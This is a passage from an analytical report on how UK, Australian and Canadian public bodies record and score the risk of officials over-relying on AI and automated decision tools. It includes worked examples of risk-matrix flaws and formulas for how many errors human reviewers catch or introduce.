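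Both statements could be true if the monthly average comes from another source, such as the share of codes that agents leave unchanged. This is a guess, as DWP doesn't explain how it calculates the figure. That share would be a poor measure of accuracy, because every wrong code an agent approved would raise it. Staff satisfaction is a weak measure for a similar reason. Agents had to correct most of the old software's matches, which they found frustrating. They should see far fewer errors now because the model is better, but they would also see fewer if they had stopped looking.

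### The fraud-assessment record

The Public Sector Fraud Authority's record *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator* does not list over-reliance as a risk, although the tool it describes depends heavily on human review. The tool uses GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, to draft assessments of how people might defraud a government scheme. It reads documents about the scheme and produces a spreadsheet of possible frauds, each with an actor, an action and an outcome. When the authority updated the record in May 2026, the tool had 143 users and could handle up to 1,000 assessments a year.

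The authority lists four risks: personal data, hallucinations, unfairness, and sensitive data. It addresses hallucinations with "human-in-the-loop feedback", which it says establishes accountability and responsibility. It also says independent fraud experts have evaluated some drafts to help the team improve the tool. That testing makes future drafts better on average, but the assessor still has to catch any invented fraud risk in an individual draft.

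That assessor is at least well placed to review the tool's output. The authority intends the tool for qualified fraud risk assessors, who would otherwise research and write the assessment themselves. They have the expertise that Government Communications asks for in a reviewer, and probably more time per document than a benefits official has per case.

A fraud missing from the draft is harder to notice than an error in one that is listed. The authority asks assessors to evaluate the relevance, specification and quality of the risks in the spreadsheet, which are all risks the tool has already found. Elsewhere it says experts will review, amend "and / or" enrich the draft, which could include adding what the tool left out. But an assessor who starts from a long, plausible list may be less likely to think of another fraud than one who starts from a blank page. The authority gives no figures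 for how often assessors add or delete anything.

It gives no accuracy figure for the drafts either. It cites expert reviews and user feedback instead, and states that these ensure the tool "consistently delivers actionable insights". User feedback can reveal only the errors that users notice.

### Five more records

Police records address reliance on a tool more directly. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police's *DARAT* describes software, still in development at the time, that would predict whether a domestic abuse incident will lead to further harm. Its list of more than 40 risks separates over-reliance from under-reliance, though it uses other names for them. In the first, officers rely on the model when they should override it. In the second, they distrust the model and override it regardless of the evidence. Listing the two separately is better practice than combining them into one category,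 as the NIST profile does.

The forces then respond to both risks in identical words, proposing good training on what the model does well and what information it used. They had not yet designed this training. Kazim and Tomlinson's account of distrust suggests that training to reduce one risk can increase the other, so the forces would need to measure both.

The records also leave it unclear what an override is supposed to achieve. The forces argue that nobody, even an expert, can reasonably be expected to judge this risk accurately from so much information, yet they expect an officer to recognise when the model is wrong. An officer might do that using information the model lacks, such as what the victim said at the door, and the forces plan to teach officers what that information is. They may also require more evidence to lower a risk grade than to raise it. That is understandable in domestic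 abuse cases, where missing a dangerous suspect could be fatal, but it would also discourage officers from correcting a grade that is too high.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a different approach. Universal Credit is the UK's main working-age benefit, and new claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment. A model picks out requests with a high risk of fraud and sends them to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee sees no risk rating and isn't told that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in a control group of other requests to guard against human bias.

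This is the most promising safeguard in these records because the employee sees no score and so doesn't have to resist the tool's advice. Some bias could remain, since an employee may assume that any request sent for review is suspicious, but the control cases make that assumption less reasonable.

The published evidence is less convincing on whether employees decide correctly. DWP says the model is around three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. That figure comes from comparing employees' decisions on high-risk requests with their decisions on the control group, so it relies on those decisions being correct, and nobody has published a test of whether they are. DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard" and says that a human makes every payment decision. But it also compares payment delays with those for advances "approved automatically", which suggests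 that reviewers do not see every request. If so, they cannot catch a fraud that neither the model nor another control picks out.

Missing flags matter more in DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, which scans around two million messages a month from Universal Credit claimants and flags those that may indicate a risk of harm. In 2024 its precision was 15.3%, so about 85 of every 100 flags were false alarms. Its recall was 79.7%, so it missed about one urgent message in five. Case managers can add or remove flags, but DWP doesn't report how often they do. DWP says they will still answer unflagged messages in the ordinary way, but an ordinary reply may come too late for someone in danger. Staff who see mostly false alarms may also start to discount the real ones.

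Even the recall figure may be too high. DWP built the model from messages that specialist staff had flagged by hand, and those staff flagged only messages containing particular keywords. An urgent message without any of those keywords could count as non-urgent in the data.

Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes* describes a tool that records conversations between social care staff and residents, then drafts a transcript and a summary. The council recognises that errors could misrepresent people, particularly those with strong accents. Its safeguards include requiring staff to check every output before it goes into the official record. These staff are better placed to catch errors than the benefits official because they were in the room and may remember what the resident said. The supplier reports 98% accuracy for transcription, but the council gives no equivalent figure for the summaries.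 The tool could leave an important remark out of a summary without an obvious gap. The council also mentions regular audits but doesn't report their results.

DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* has the least informative risk section. The scanner reads about 25,000 letters and other documents a day and lists people who may need urgent help, including those at risk of suicide. DWP says nobody identified a key risk at any stage. An analytics team assesses the daily list before passing it on, but anyone the scanner misses won't be on that list. They would depend on the ordinary casework that DWP says continues alongside the scanner.

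| Record | Names over-reliance? | Scores it? | Relies on people for other risks? | Measures the human check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWP, medical matching | Yes, as review that "is not meaningful" | No | Yes, for wrong matches and bias | No |
| Public Sector Fraud Authority, fraud assessments | No | No | Yes, for hallucinations | No |
| Hampshire and Thames Valley Police, domestic abuse | Yes, in other words | No | An officer makes the final decision | No, tool not yet in use |
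| DWP, benefit advances | No, but hides the model's rating from reviewers | No | Yes, as the "ultimate safeguard" | No |
| DWP, urgent messages | No | No | Yes, for wrong and missing flags | No |
| Newcastle City Council, case notes | No | No | Yes, for wrong transcripts and summaries | No, mentions audits without results |
| DWP, scanned letters | No | No | Lists no risks | No |

None of the seven records lists a risk under the phrase "over-reliance on automated outcomes". Two describe the problem in quite different words, so a keyword search for "over-reliance" would miss both risk entries.

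### What the records cannot show

These seven records are a convenience sample found through searches. All are British and four come from DWP, so they may reflect that department's drafting habits more than those of government in general. They show that a department can publish a record without naming over-reliance or measuring how well its human check works, but not what share of departments do so, in the UK or in countries such as the Netherlands that have their own registers.

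A short list of risks doesn't show that a tool is safe, either. In the table above, DWP's medical-matching team looks more worried about its reviewers than the letter-scanner team does, perhaps only because it was more candid. UK government guidance warns that publishing a record can attract media attention, and advises departments to have senior leaders and communications staff approve it first. A team that expects this scrutiny may prefer not to volunteer that its human check might be a formality.

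Internal documents may hold much more than the published records. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), a campaign group's complaint to the data-protection regulator, attaches a redacted impact assessment, separate manuals for managers and caseworkers, and a training guide. Such manuals could show what a caseworker must do to reject a recommendation. Departments can also leave out of published records any information that freedom-of-information law would let them withhold. DWP left out the number of advances its model refers for review, so readers can't work out how many each employee has to handle.

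The records also don't show whether staff follow the safeguards. Newcastle tells social workers to do a "thorough review" of every case note, which may be difficult for those with four visits that day. The public register entry for Avola, the Dutch welfare tool, didn't show whether staff followed its safeguards either.

Privacy International's *PI recommendations on algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2026), which appears to address companies, proposes that registers include how much staff capacity goes into human review and how long each review should take. It would help if public bodies published these figures too. If a register showed that officials had eleven minutes to review three months of bank statements, readers would have good reason to doubt that they catch errors, though a generous time allowance wouldn't prove that they do.

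## How likelihood-times-impact scoring treats over-reliance

None of those seven British records includes a risk score, but the UK Government's AI Risk Management Toolkit explains how to calculate one. A team rates each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two ratings to get a score between 1 and 25. Teams usually treat a human check as a reason to choose a lower likelihood rating.

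### The UK scales

The toolkit offers a standard scale for likelihood and a long table of thresholds for impact. The thresholds below matter most for a benefits tool.

| Rating | Likelihood | Financial loss to the organisation | Cost to citizens | Rise in complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under £1,000 | Under 1% |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 | £1,000 to £5,000 | 1% to 2% |
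| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5,000 to £20,000 | 2% to 4% |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million | £20,000 to £100,000 | 4% to 8% |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million | Over £100,000 | Over 8% |

The impact levels also have names, from "negligible" at 1 to "catastrophic" at 5. If a risk could have several outcomes, the team either uses the highest impact rating or combines weighted ratings for each outcome. It may also give some kinds of risk more weight than others. For example, the owners of an internal system might care less about financial risk than about whether people can contest its outputs.

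The team then compares the risk with its risk appetite, the amount of risk the organisation is willing to accept. The toolkit describes five levels of appetite, from "averse" to "eager", in words rather than scores. A department with a "cautious" appetite on fairness accepts projects that have little chance of significantly affecting people's rights, if the benefits outweigh the risk and the department takes steps to reduce it. The toolkit doesn't explain whether a score of 8 or 12 counts as "little chance", so each department needs its own cut-off. It recommends that departments define measurable levels of appetite and have their boards approve them.

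At the stricter "minimal" level, a department may accept a low chance of unfairness only if the project is essential and the team takes significant steps to eliminate the risk, such as putting a human in the loop. A department could therefore bring a project within its risk appetite by adding a human check without knowing what share of errors the check catches.

Evidence for the likelihood rating is often limited because new AI projects have little history. The toolkit recommends combining past data, model tests, expert judgement and trials during development. Model tests measure things like accuracy, precision and recall, which describe the tool's errors before anyone reviews its outputs. Past data can include user errors, but only those that somebody noticed. Trials are more promising, since a team could design one to measure how many wrong outputs people let through.

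### One case or a year of cases

The toolkit doesn't define the period or number of cases a likelihood covers, so a 5% likelihood could apply to one case, a month of cases or the whole life of the system.

Suppose the invented benefits tool handles 5,000 cases a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of containing an error that the official fails to catch, for an average of five uncaught errors a year. A team that rates the likelihood per case would call the risk "rare", while a team that rates it per year would call it "almost certain", because the chance of at least one uncaught error in a year is 99.3% (1 − 0.999^5,000). If both teams rate the impact as 4, the first gets a score of 4 and the second gets 20.

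| Unit | Cases | Chance of at least one uncaught error | Likelihood rating | Score at impact 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One case | 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 4 |
| A week | 100 | 9.5% | 2 | 8 |
| A month | 417 | 34.1% | 3 | 12 |
| A quarter | 1,250 | 71.4% | 4 | 16 |
| A year | 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 | 20 |

The tool and the officials are the same in every row. If the department's cut-off score were 10, it would accept the risk when its staff considered a period of weeks but reject it when they considered a period of months.

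A year is a more sensible unit than a case for a tool that runs all year, but in a large service, a yearly rating for "at least one error" is useless for tracking over-reliance. Once a service lets through more than about 1.6 errors a year on average, the chance of at least one exceeds 80% and the rating reaches its maximum of 5. If the benefits office halved its uncaught errors from five a year, the chance of at least one would still be 92% and the rating would still be 5. The rating would also be 5 if officials stopped reading the bank statements and uncaught errors rose to 500 a year.

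The department could fix this by putting a number in the risk description, such as "more than 50 claimants a year get a wrong award because an official approved a wrong category". The likelihood would then depend on the share of errors that officials catch, but a department that has never tested its human check has little basis for estimating that share.

The 99.3% figure also assumes that errors occur independently, but software errors tend to recur. Suppose they came in batches of five, perhaps because a large employer had changed its payment references, with an average of one batch a year. The chance of at least one error in a year would fall to about 63%, and the likelihood rating would drop to 4, even though the average number of claimants affected would be the same. A year with three batches would be much worse than the register indicated.

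### One claimant or two thousand

Impact ratings have a similar problem, because the toolkit doesn't specify whether "cost to citizens" means the cost to each person or to all of them. Suppose a wrong award costs a claimant £900 before anyone corrects it. On the toolkit's scale, that loss is "negligible", even if it leaves her unable to pay the rent. At the same error rate, a national service with two million cases a year would have about 2,000 such claimants. Together they would lose £1.8 million, eighteen times the threshold for "catastrophic".

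For the national service, a team that based likelihood on one case and impact on one claimant would score the risk at 1. A team that used yearly totals for both would score it at 25, and a team that used a yearly total for only one of them would score it at 5 (1 × 5). The same service could therefore receive any of three scores from the same facts.

The thresholds for delay raise the same issue. A delay of more than 24 hours in access to a service counts as catastrophic, so waiting two days for the right amount seems to rate as a worse outcome than being £900 short. The threshold may be meant for outages that affect everybody, but a team has to guess whether it is.

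The £900 also might not count at all. The toolkit defines cost to citizens as the extra money they have to spend because of delays or inaccuracies, and a smaller award is lost income rather than extra spending. It isn't a financial loss to the department either, because the department saves money by underpaying people until it has to pay them back. An overpayment is a loss to the department, so on a literal reading the scale captures errors that favour claimants better than errors that hurt them.

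Complaints are a poor substitute. Suppose the national service normally receives 10,000 complaints a year. If half of the 2,000 underpaid claimants complained, the total would rise by 10%, which is catastrophic on the toolkit's scale. If only one in fifty noticed the error and complained, it would rise by 0.4%, which is negligible. The claimants would lose £1.8 million in either case. A department whose letters showed people more clearly how it had classified their payments might even receive a higher impact rating, because more of them would notice the error.

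How much the lack of complaints lowers the score depends on how the team combines the ratings for different outcomes. If the team takes the highest rating, the £1.8 million loss sets the impact at 5 and the lack of complaints makes no difference. If it averages a cost rating of 5 and a complaint rating of 1, the impact falls to 3. With a likelihood of 5, the risk score then drops from 25 to 15 because the victims didn't notice. Taking the highest rating is therefore safer when scoring over-reliance.

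### Three risks behind one official

Scoring risks separately also hides how much one weak human check can affect several entries. In this invented register, the check lowers the likelihood scores of three risks from 4 to 2 each.

| Risk | Score without the check | Score with the check |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misreads payments and claimants get wrong awards | 4 × 4 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| The tool is less accurate for people with irregular pay | 4 × 4 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
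| The tool overlooks signs that a claimant is in hardship | 4 × 4 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Officials approve outputs without examining the evidence | Not applicable | 3 × 3 = 9 |

If officials stop examining the evidence, the scores for the first three risks all return to 16. No row in the register shows this, so a manager reading down the right-hand column would see four moderate risks and miss that a single failure could make three of them serious at once.

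The scores are also inconsistent with one another. A likelihood of 3 means a 20% to 50% chance that the review is weak. If we use the middle of each band, the review has a 35% chance of being weak, and each of the first three risks has a 65% chance of occurring if the review is weak and a 12.5% chance if it works. Each risk's overall likelihood is then 35% of 65% plus 65% of 12.5%, or about 31%. That falls in band 3, so the score should be 12 rather than 8. The score of 8 was calculated as though the check were certain to work, even though another row of the register records that it might not.

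The chance that all three risks occur together changes far more. If they were independent and each had a 12.5% chance of occurring, all three would occur together about 0.2% of the time. If they share a check that has a 35% chance of being weak, the figure is about 9.7%, roughly fifty times as high. This assumes the risks are otherwise unconnected, so the true figure could be higher, since the same bad data could cause all three. The UK toolkit includes a dashboard meant to show the chances of different degrees of success and failure. If the dashboard treated the rows as independent, it would greatly understate the chance of a large failure.

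The impact rating of 3 in the last row is also hard to defend. A weak review that lets an error through leads to a wrong award or an overlooked person in hardship, and both of those have an impact rating of 4 in the register. Rating the weak review lower treats it as an administrative lapse.

A team could deal with most of this by giving each of the three risks a second score, showing what the score would be if the check failed. A map of causes would also help, because it would show the check once, linked to everything that depends on it. According to the UK Government, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is already mapping the causes of common AI risks.

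### Multiplying the ratings

Even if a department avoids these mistakes by using the same units throughout and linking its rows, it still has to multiply two ratings, which is strange because the ratings are ordinal. They rank levels without measuring the distance between them. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but it isn't twice as bad. On the UK scale for financial loss, each level's threshold is four or five times the one before. Moving from impact 4 to impact 5 raises the threshold from £200,000 to £1 million but the risk score by only a quarter.

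Likelihood-times-impact scoring can put risks in the wrong order. A 90% chance of losing £12,000 scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, giving a total of 10. A 19% chance of losing £900,000 scores 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact, giving a total of 8. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the amount, is £10,800 for the first risk and £171,000 for the second. A department with a cut-off between 8 and 10 would reject the first risk and accept the second, although the second has an expected loss about sixteen times as large.

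A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, in which each cell has a rating or a colour. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox compared these ratings with the underlying quantities and concluded that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. Many pairs share a rating even though one risk is far larger, and in others the smaller risk gets the higher rating.

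Cox also set out conditions that a sensible matrix should meet. The weakest is that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. He proved that a matrix can't meet even this condition if a top-category cell shares an edge with a bottom-category cell. Each cell covers a range, so a risk near the high end of the bottom-category cell will be larger than one near the low end of the top-category cell next to it. Matrices therefore need a middle category to separate the two. A department that uses its scores only to accept or reject risks has no middle category, so on Cox's reasoning it will accept some risks that are larger than others it rejects.

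Cox showed that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood falls as impact rises. For example, a matrix might have two rows and two columns, with likelihood and impact both running from 0 to 1 and each divided at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are below 0.5 and medium if only one is. If the two values always add up to 0.75, a risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and an impact of 0.1 is medium, and its true size (likelihood times impact) is 0.065. A risk with 0.375 for each is low, but its true size is 0.14. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one, so a manager who trusted the matrix would do worse than one who chose at random.

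That pattern is plausible for over-reliance. An official is more likely to notice a £4,000 mistake than a £40 one, so the errors he misses should include many small ones and a few large ones. Cox's example shows why scoring could rank frequent small errors above a rare and very damaging one, although the complete reversal depends on his choice of numbers, and real risks won't fit the pattern so exactly.

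Later work has mostly tried to repair the matrix rather than dispute the mathematics. Evan Levine argued in 2012 for logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the probability or the loss by the same amount. Adding the two ratings then gives a score that roughly matches the size of the risk. The UK toolkit's financial thresholds are already close to logarithmic, but its likelihood bands aren't, and it multiplies the ratings instead of adding them. Nijs Jan Duijm's *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015) accepted many of the criticisms and suggested plotting risks on continuous scales, so that two risks in the same cell don't look identical.

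Better scales won't help much if people can't agree on the ratings. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), David Ball and John Watt had people rate hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Ratings for the same hazard varied widely, even after the assessors had time to reflect and learn. Ball and Watt attributed this partly to differences in beliefs and worldviews. Assessors are unlikely to agree more closely about over-reliance on a new tool, which is less familiar than leisure hazards.

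### Ranking and discussion

Defenders of matrices can reasonably reply that nobody should treat a score of 16 as a measurement, and that scoring helps a team put a long list of risks in rough order and discuss it with people from different jobs. The Assist team, for example, needed some way to choose among more than 100 hypothetical risks. It might have spent months estimating probabilities for all of them and still been wrong about most.

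Discussion resolves confusion over units fairly well, because someone can point out that half the team is rating likelihood per case and the other half per year, and the team can then choose one. Ranking the risks doesn't reveal the mismatch, because a list that mixes units will be in the wrong order but look normal. Even with one unit, a large service may rate nearly every risk of an uncaught error as almost certain, so the ranking would depend on impact alone.

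The quality of a discussion about impact depends on who takes part. A welfare adviser could explain that claimants rarely know how the department classified their payments. The team might then stop relying on complaint counts, but it would still not know how many claimants had lost money.

In the invented register, one official's weak review scores 9 and the three risks that depend on it score 8 each, so a team working down the list would rightly reach the review first. But it leads by only one point. If the team had rated a weak review as "unlikely" rather than "possible", it would have scored 6 and come last.

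The defence is weakest against Cox, because he found that matrices rank risks badly. Any sensible matrix will still rank a near-certain loss of millions above a remote chance of losing a few pounds, but a team can usually rank such extremes without one.

It also covers only some of the ways governments use scores. A team that compares a score with its risk appetite to decide whether to proceed is using the score for more than discussion. *How People Understand Risk Matrices, and How Matrix Design Can Improve Their Use* (Sutherland et al., 2022) gives another reason for caution. In its two online experiments, with 2,699 participants, matrices did not always help people understand risks better than plain text did. Labels that showed how unevenly the levels were spaced did improve understanding, and a department could add them easily.

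### Australia's levels in words

Australian agencies also combine likelihood with consequence, but they read the result from a grid instead of multiplying numbers. This avoids suggesting that one risk is exactly twice as large as another. Cox's criticism still applies, because it concerns grids of this kind.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*, the Australian list of eight harms discussed earlier, has no monetary thresholds. For unfair discrimination, the levels rise from a small number of individuals to a broad spectrum of the population, so an assessor is less likely to rate 2,000 losses as if they were one. But the wording is vague. For harm to people, "noticeable negative effects on the public" are rated moderate and "significant public harm" is rated major, and two careful assessors could disagree about which describes 2,000 people who are each £900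 short.

The Australian table has a version of the complaints problem in how it rates damage to the government's reputation. The damage is minor when the government itself sees poor management, major when there are high-profile negative stories, and severe when a minister expresses a loss of confidence in the agency. These are reasonable measures of reputation, but an error that neither officials nor claimants notice has no consequence on this scale until somebody discovers it.

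### Canada's points

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire scored by adding up points, and to release the results before an automated decision system goes into use. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this requirement also applies to systems that support decisions, even when an official makes the final one.

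The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the current scoring, as of May 2026:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The total is the raw impact score.
2. It answers 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points.
3. If it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
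4. The resulting percentage sets the impact level, which is Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

The questionnaire has no likelihood scale, so assessors don't have to choose between a probability per case and a probability per year. But the score also includes no estimate of how often the system will be wrong. The points cover features that might make errors more likely or more harmful, such as how long the effects of a decision last and whether anyone can reverse them. Questions about data carry a maximum of 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact.

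Canada's limit on the deduction is a strength because it stops a department from making a dangerous system look safe just by promising that someone will review its outputs. All mitigations together can reduce the score by only 15%, whereas one human check halved three scores in the invented British-style register.

The 80% threshold is less sensible. Suppose a system has a raw impact score of 90, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. With 61 mitigation points it stays there, but a 62nd point qualifies it for the deduction, which lowers its score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves it to Level II. One extra safeguard can therefore change the level, but points above 62 have no further effect.

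The level determines how much human involvement the directive requires. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft that preceded the amendments of June 2025, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and people must review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. At Levels I and II, the system can decide without direct human involvement, although people take part in quality assurance and can override it.

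As a result, measures meant to support human judgement can help remove the requirement for it. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists a log of overrides and training on automation bias among the mitigation questions. If either one brought a department over the 80% threshold, the system could move from Level III to Level II, where no official has to make the decision. The department could still choose to keep the official.

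An older assessment shows how few points can depend on the human role. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* from Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) describes an AI assistant for staff clearing a backlog of federal pay cases. The assistant summarises each case and recommends what to do, and a compensation agent decides. The project's raw impact score was 54. Its 38 mitigation points were enough for the deduction, which lowered the score to 46 and placed the project in Level II.

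Supporting an agent's decision, which the questionnaire calls partial automation, added 2 points to the raw score. Connecting to other IT systems added 4. Allowing agents to override the system earned 2 mitigation points, and logging those overrides earned 1. The project was still in its design phase, so these points were for what the department planned to do. Departments must complete the assessment again before a system goes into use, and can then correct their answers about any plans they haven't carried out.

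Some of PSPC's answers also show that a score can correspond only loosely to a risk. PSPC rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate because the assistant would spare agents repetitive work and reduce their stress. That answer added a point more than "little to no impact" would have, so a benefit raised the project's risk score. For economic interests, PSPC chose "little to no impact" and explained that the tool might save money and resolve more cases. It didn't discuss what would happen to an employee if the agent handling her case accepted a wrong recommendation about her pay.

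Scores like these are hard to compare over time. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the designers have repeatedly revised the questions and the scoring, and call the assessment a work in progress. The most recent overhaul came with the June 2025 amendments, when the government added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. This instruction deserves another look because, although it cautiously denies departments credit on mitigation questions, it rewards them with a lower risk score when they don't know the answer to a risk question.

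The 2024 draft of the directive also required departments to document overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and to use these records to find and correct problems. The records would give a department more information than a yes-or-no answer. But override counts don't show how many wrong outputs officers approved, and the 2025 questionnaire has no question about that.

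## Calculating how many errors a human check lets through

A department can calculate how many wrong decisions remain after an official has reviewed the tool's outputs from four quantities:

- *N*, the number of cases
- *e*, the tool's error rate
- *c*, the catch rate for wrong outputs
- *f*, the false override rate, or the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes

The tool produces *Ne* wrong outputs, and the reviewer misses a share 1 − *c* of them. It also produces *N*(1 − *e*) correct outputs, and the reviewer spoils a share *f* of those. Together these give:

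**Final errors = *N*[*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]**

An error counts as caught only if the reviewer corrects it. If the official in the invented benefits case realised that the £900 wasn't earnings but relabelled it as a gift, the output would still be wrong and the error would count as missed in the formula.

Suppose the tool handles 10,000 cases with an error rate of 5%, and the official has a catch rate of 50% and a false override rate of 3%. He corrects 250 of the 500 wrong outputs, but he also changes 285 of the 9,500 correct ones. The 250 errors he missed and the 285 he introduced add up to 535, which raises the error rate to 5.35%. Without his check, the department would have made 35 fewer errors.

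Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, that is, if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so the catch rate must be more than 19 times the false override rate. The multiple is 4 for a tool that is wrong 20% of the time and 99 for one that is wrong 1% of the time, so a reviewer has to be more careful about disagreeing with a more accurate tool.

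This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they may not be. If each error the official caught would have done twice as much harm as each one he introduced, his 250 corrections would outweigh his 285 mistakes.

The formula also compares a reviewed tool only with an unreviewed one. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding goal, "synergy", in which people and AI together eventually do better than either would alone. If officials categorising payments without the tool got 4% wrong, a reviewed tool with a final error rate of 4.5% would fall short of that goal, even though the review had reduced errors.

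### What an override rate can show

Departments can count overrides easily because the software can log every change. The override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, which counts right and wrong changes together. If a tool has an error rate of 2% and officials override 2% of its outputs, they may have caught every error or none.

| Review of 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Final errors |
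|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Right half the time | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Random | 4 | 196 | 392 |
| Always mistaken | 0 | 200 | 400 |

The log would show 200 overrides in each row. Final errors range from none to twice as many as the tool made by itself.

An override rate is more informative when it is well below the error rate, because it sets a ceiling on the catch rate. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and officials change 2% of its outputs, they can't be catching more than a fifth of its errors. To calculate this ceiling, the department needs to know the error rate from another source, and the true catch rate could be anywhere between zero and that ceiling.

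The department would learn more by having a specialist re-examine a sample of overridden cases. If most of the overrides were right, the department can conclude that the review is reducing errors, even without knowing the tool's error rate. To estimate how many errors officials miss, the specialist would also have to examine cases the officials left unchanged, which takes longer because there are far more of them and most are probably fine.

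### A better tool and a weaker check

An improvement in the tool can be lost if the people reviewing its output become less careful. For example, the old version of DWP's medical-matching software was 35% accurate and produced 6,500 wrong codes per 10,000 conditions, while the new model is 91.4% accurate and produces 860. The catch rates below are hypothetical.

| Software | Wrong codes per 10,000 | Hypothetical catch rate | Wrong codes left |
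|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 6,500 | 95% | 325 |
| New | 860 | 60% | 344 |

On these assumptions, a model that makes less than a seventh as many errors leaves slightly more of them in claimants' records. To break even, checkers would have to catch about 62% of the model's 860 errors, which would also leave about 325. If the model's accuracy is really the 87% from DWP's test, it produces 1,300 wrong codes and checkers would have to catch 75% of them.

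These calculations leave out false overrides, where an agent changes a correct code to a wrong one. Including them would make the comparison less favourable to the new model, because it gives agents many more correct codes to change by mistake. With a false override rate of 1% for both, the break-even catch rate rises from 62% to about 69%.

A fall from 95% to 60% is a guess, but there is reason to expect some fall. When two in every three codes were wrong, agents had to read the claimant's own words to do their job. They may read less closely when only about one in twelve is wrong, because people can become less vigilant when errors are rare. DWP might still prefer the new model even if it left 19 more errors, because on these figures agents would make about 5,700 fewer corrections per 10,000 conditions.

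### Ability and willingness to object

Two reviewers with different catch rates may be equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, because one may object more often. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong outputs from their tendency to object. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, which tends to be higher for wrong outputs, and that the reviewer objects when the suspicion passes a threshold.

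The formulas use a function *z*, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 because half the curve lies below its centre, and *z*(3%) is −1.88.

**Ability = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)**

**Reluctance to object = −½[*z*(*c*) + *z*(*f*)]**

Textbooks call ability *d′* ("d-prime") and reluctance the criterion. The official with a catch rate of 50% and a false override rate of 3% has an ability of 1.88 and a reluctance of 0.94. The table shows what would happen if his threshold moved while his ability stayed the same, and if his ability improved. The tool's error rate is 5% throughout.

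| Reviewer | Ability | Reluctance | Catch rate | False override rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reluctant | 1.88 | 1.61 | 25% | 0.53% | 4.25% |
| As before | 1.88 | 0.94 | 50% | 3% | 5.35% |
| More willing | 1.88 | 0.10 | 80% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| Better informed | 3.00 | 0.98 | 70% | 0.67% | 2.1% |

Raising the catch rate from 50% to 80% nearly triples the final error rate. For a reviewer of this ability, the best threshold catches only about a quarter of the errors. A department that judged its reviewers by catch rate alone would therefore reward the worst result in the table.

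Warning reviewers to be more sceptical mostly moves their threshold, while giving them more time or better evidence is more likely to improve their ability. A department has to measure both rates before and after a change to find out whether it affected threshold or ability.

These formulas assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones, but real suspicion may not. They also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because *z* is infinite at those values. An official who never spoiled a correct output in a small test would appear to have unlimited ability unless the analyst applied a correction.

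### Adding a second reviewer

A department with a poor catch rate might add another reviewer. If each reviewer misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US nuclear regulator, define two events as independent if the probability of one is the same whether or not the other has happened. If two officials had the same training and look at the same screen, their misses are unlikely to be independent.

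The psychologist Alan Swain and his colleague Henry Guttmann devised a correction for operators in nuclear plants as part of their Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). They set out the technique in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, published in final form in 1983. In the formulas below, *k* is the share of errors a reviewer would miss when working independently. Each formula gives the share she misses among errors her colleague has already missed.

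| Level of dependence | Formula | Second reviewer's miss rate if *k* is 10% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
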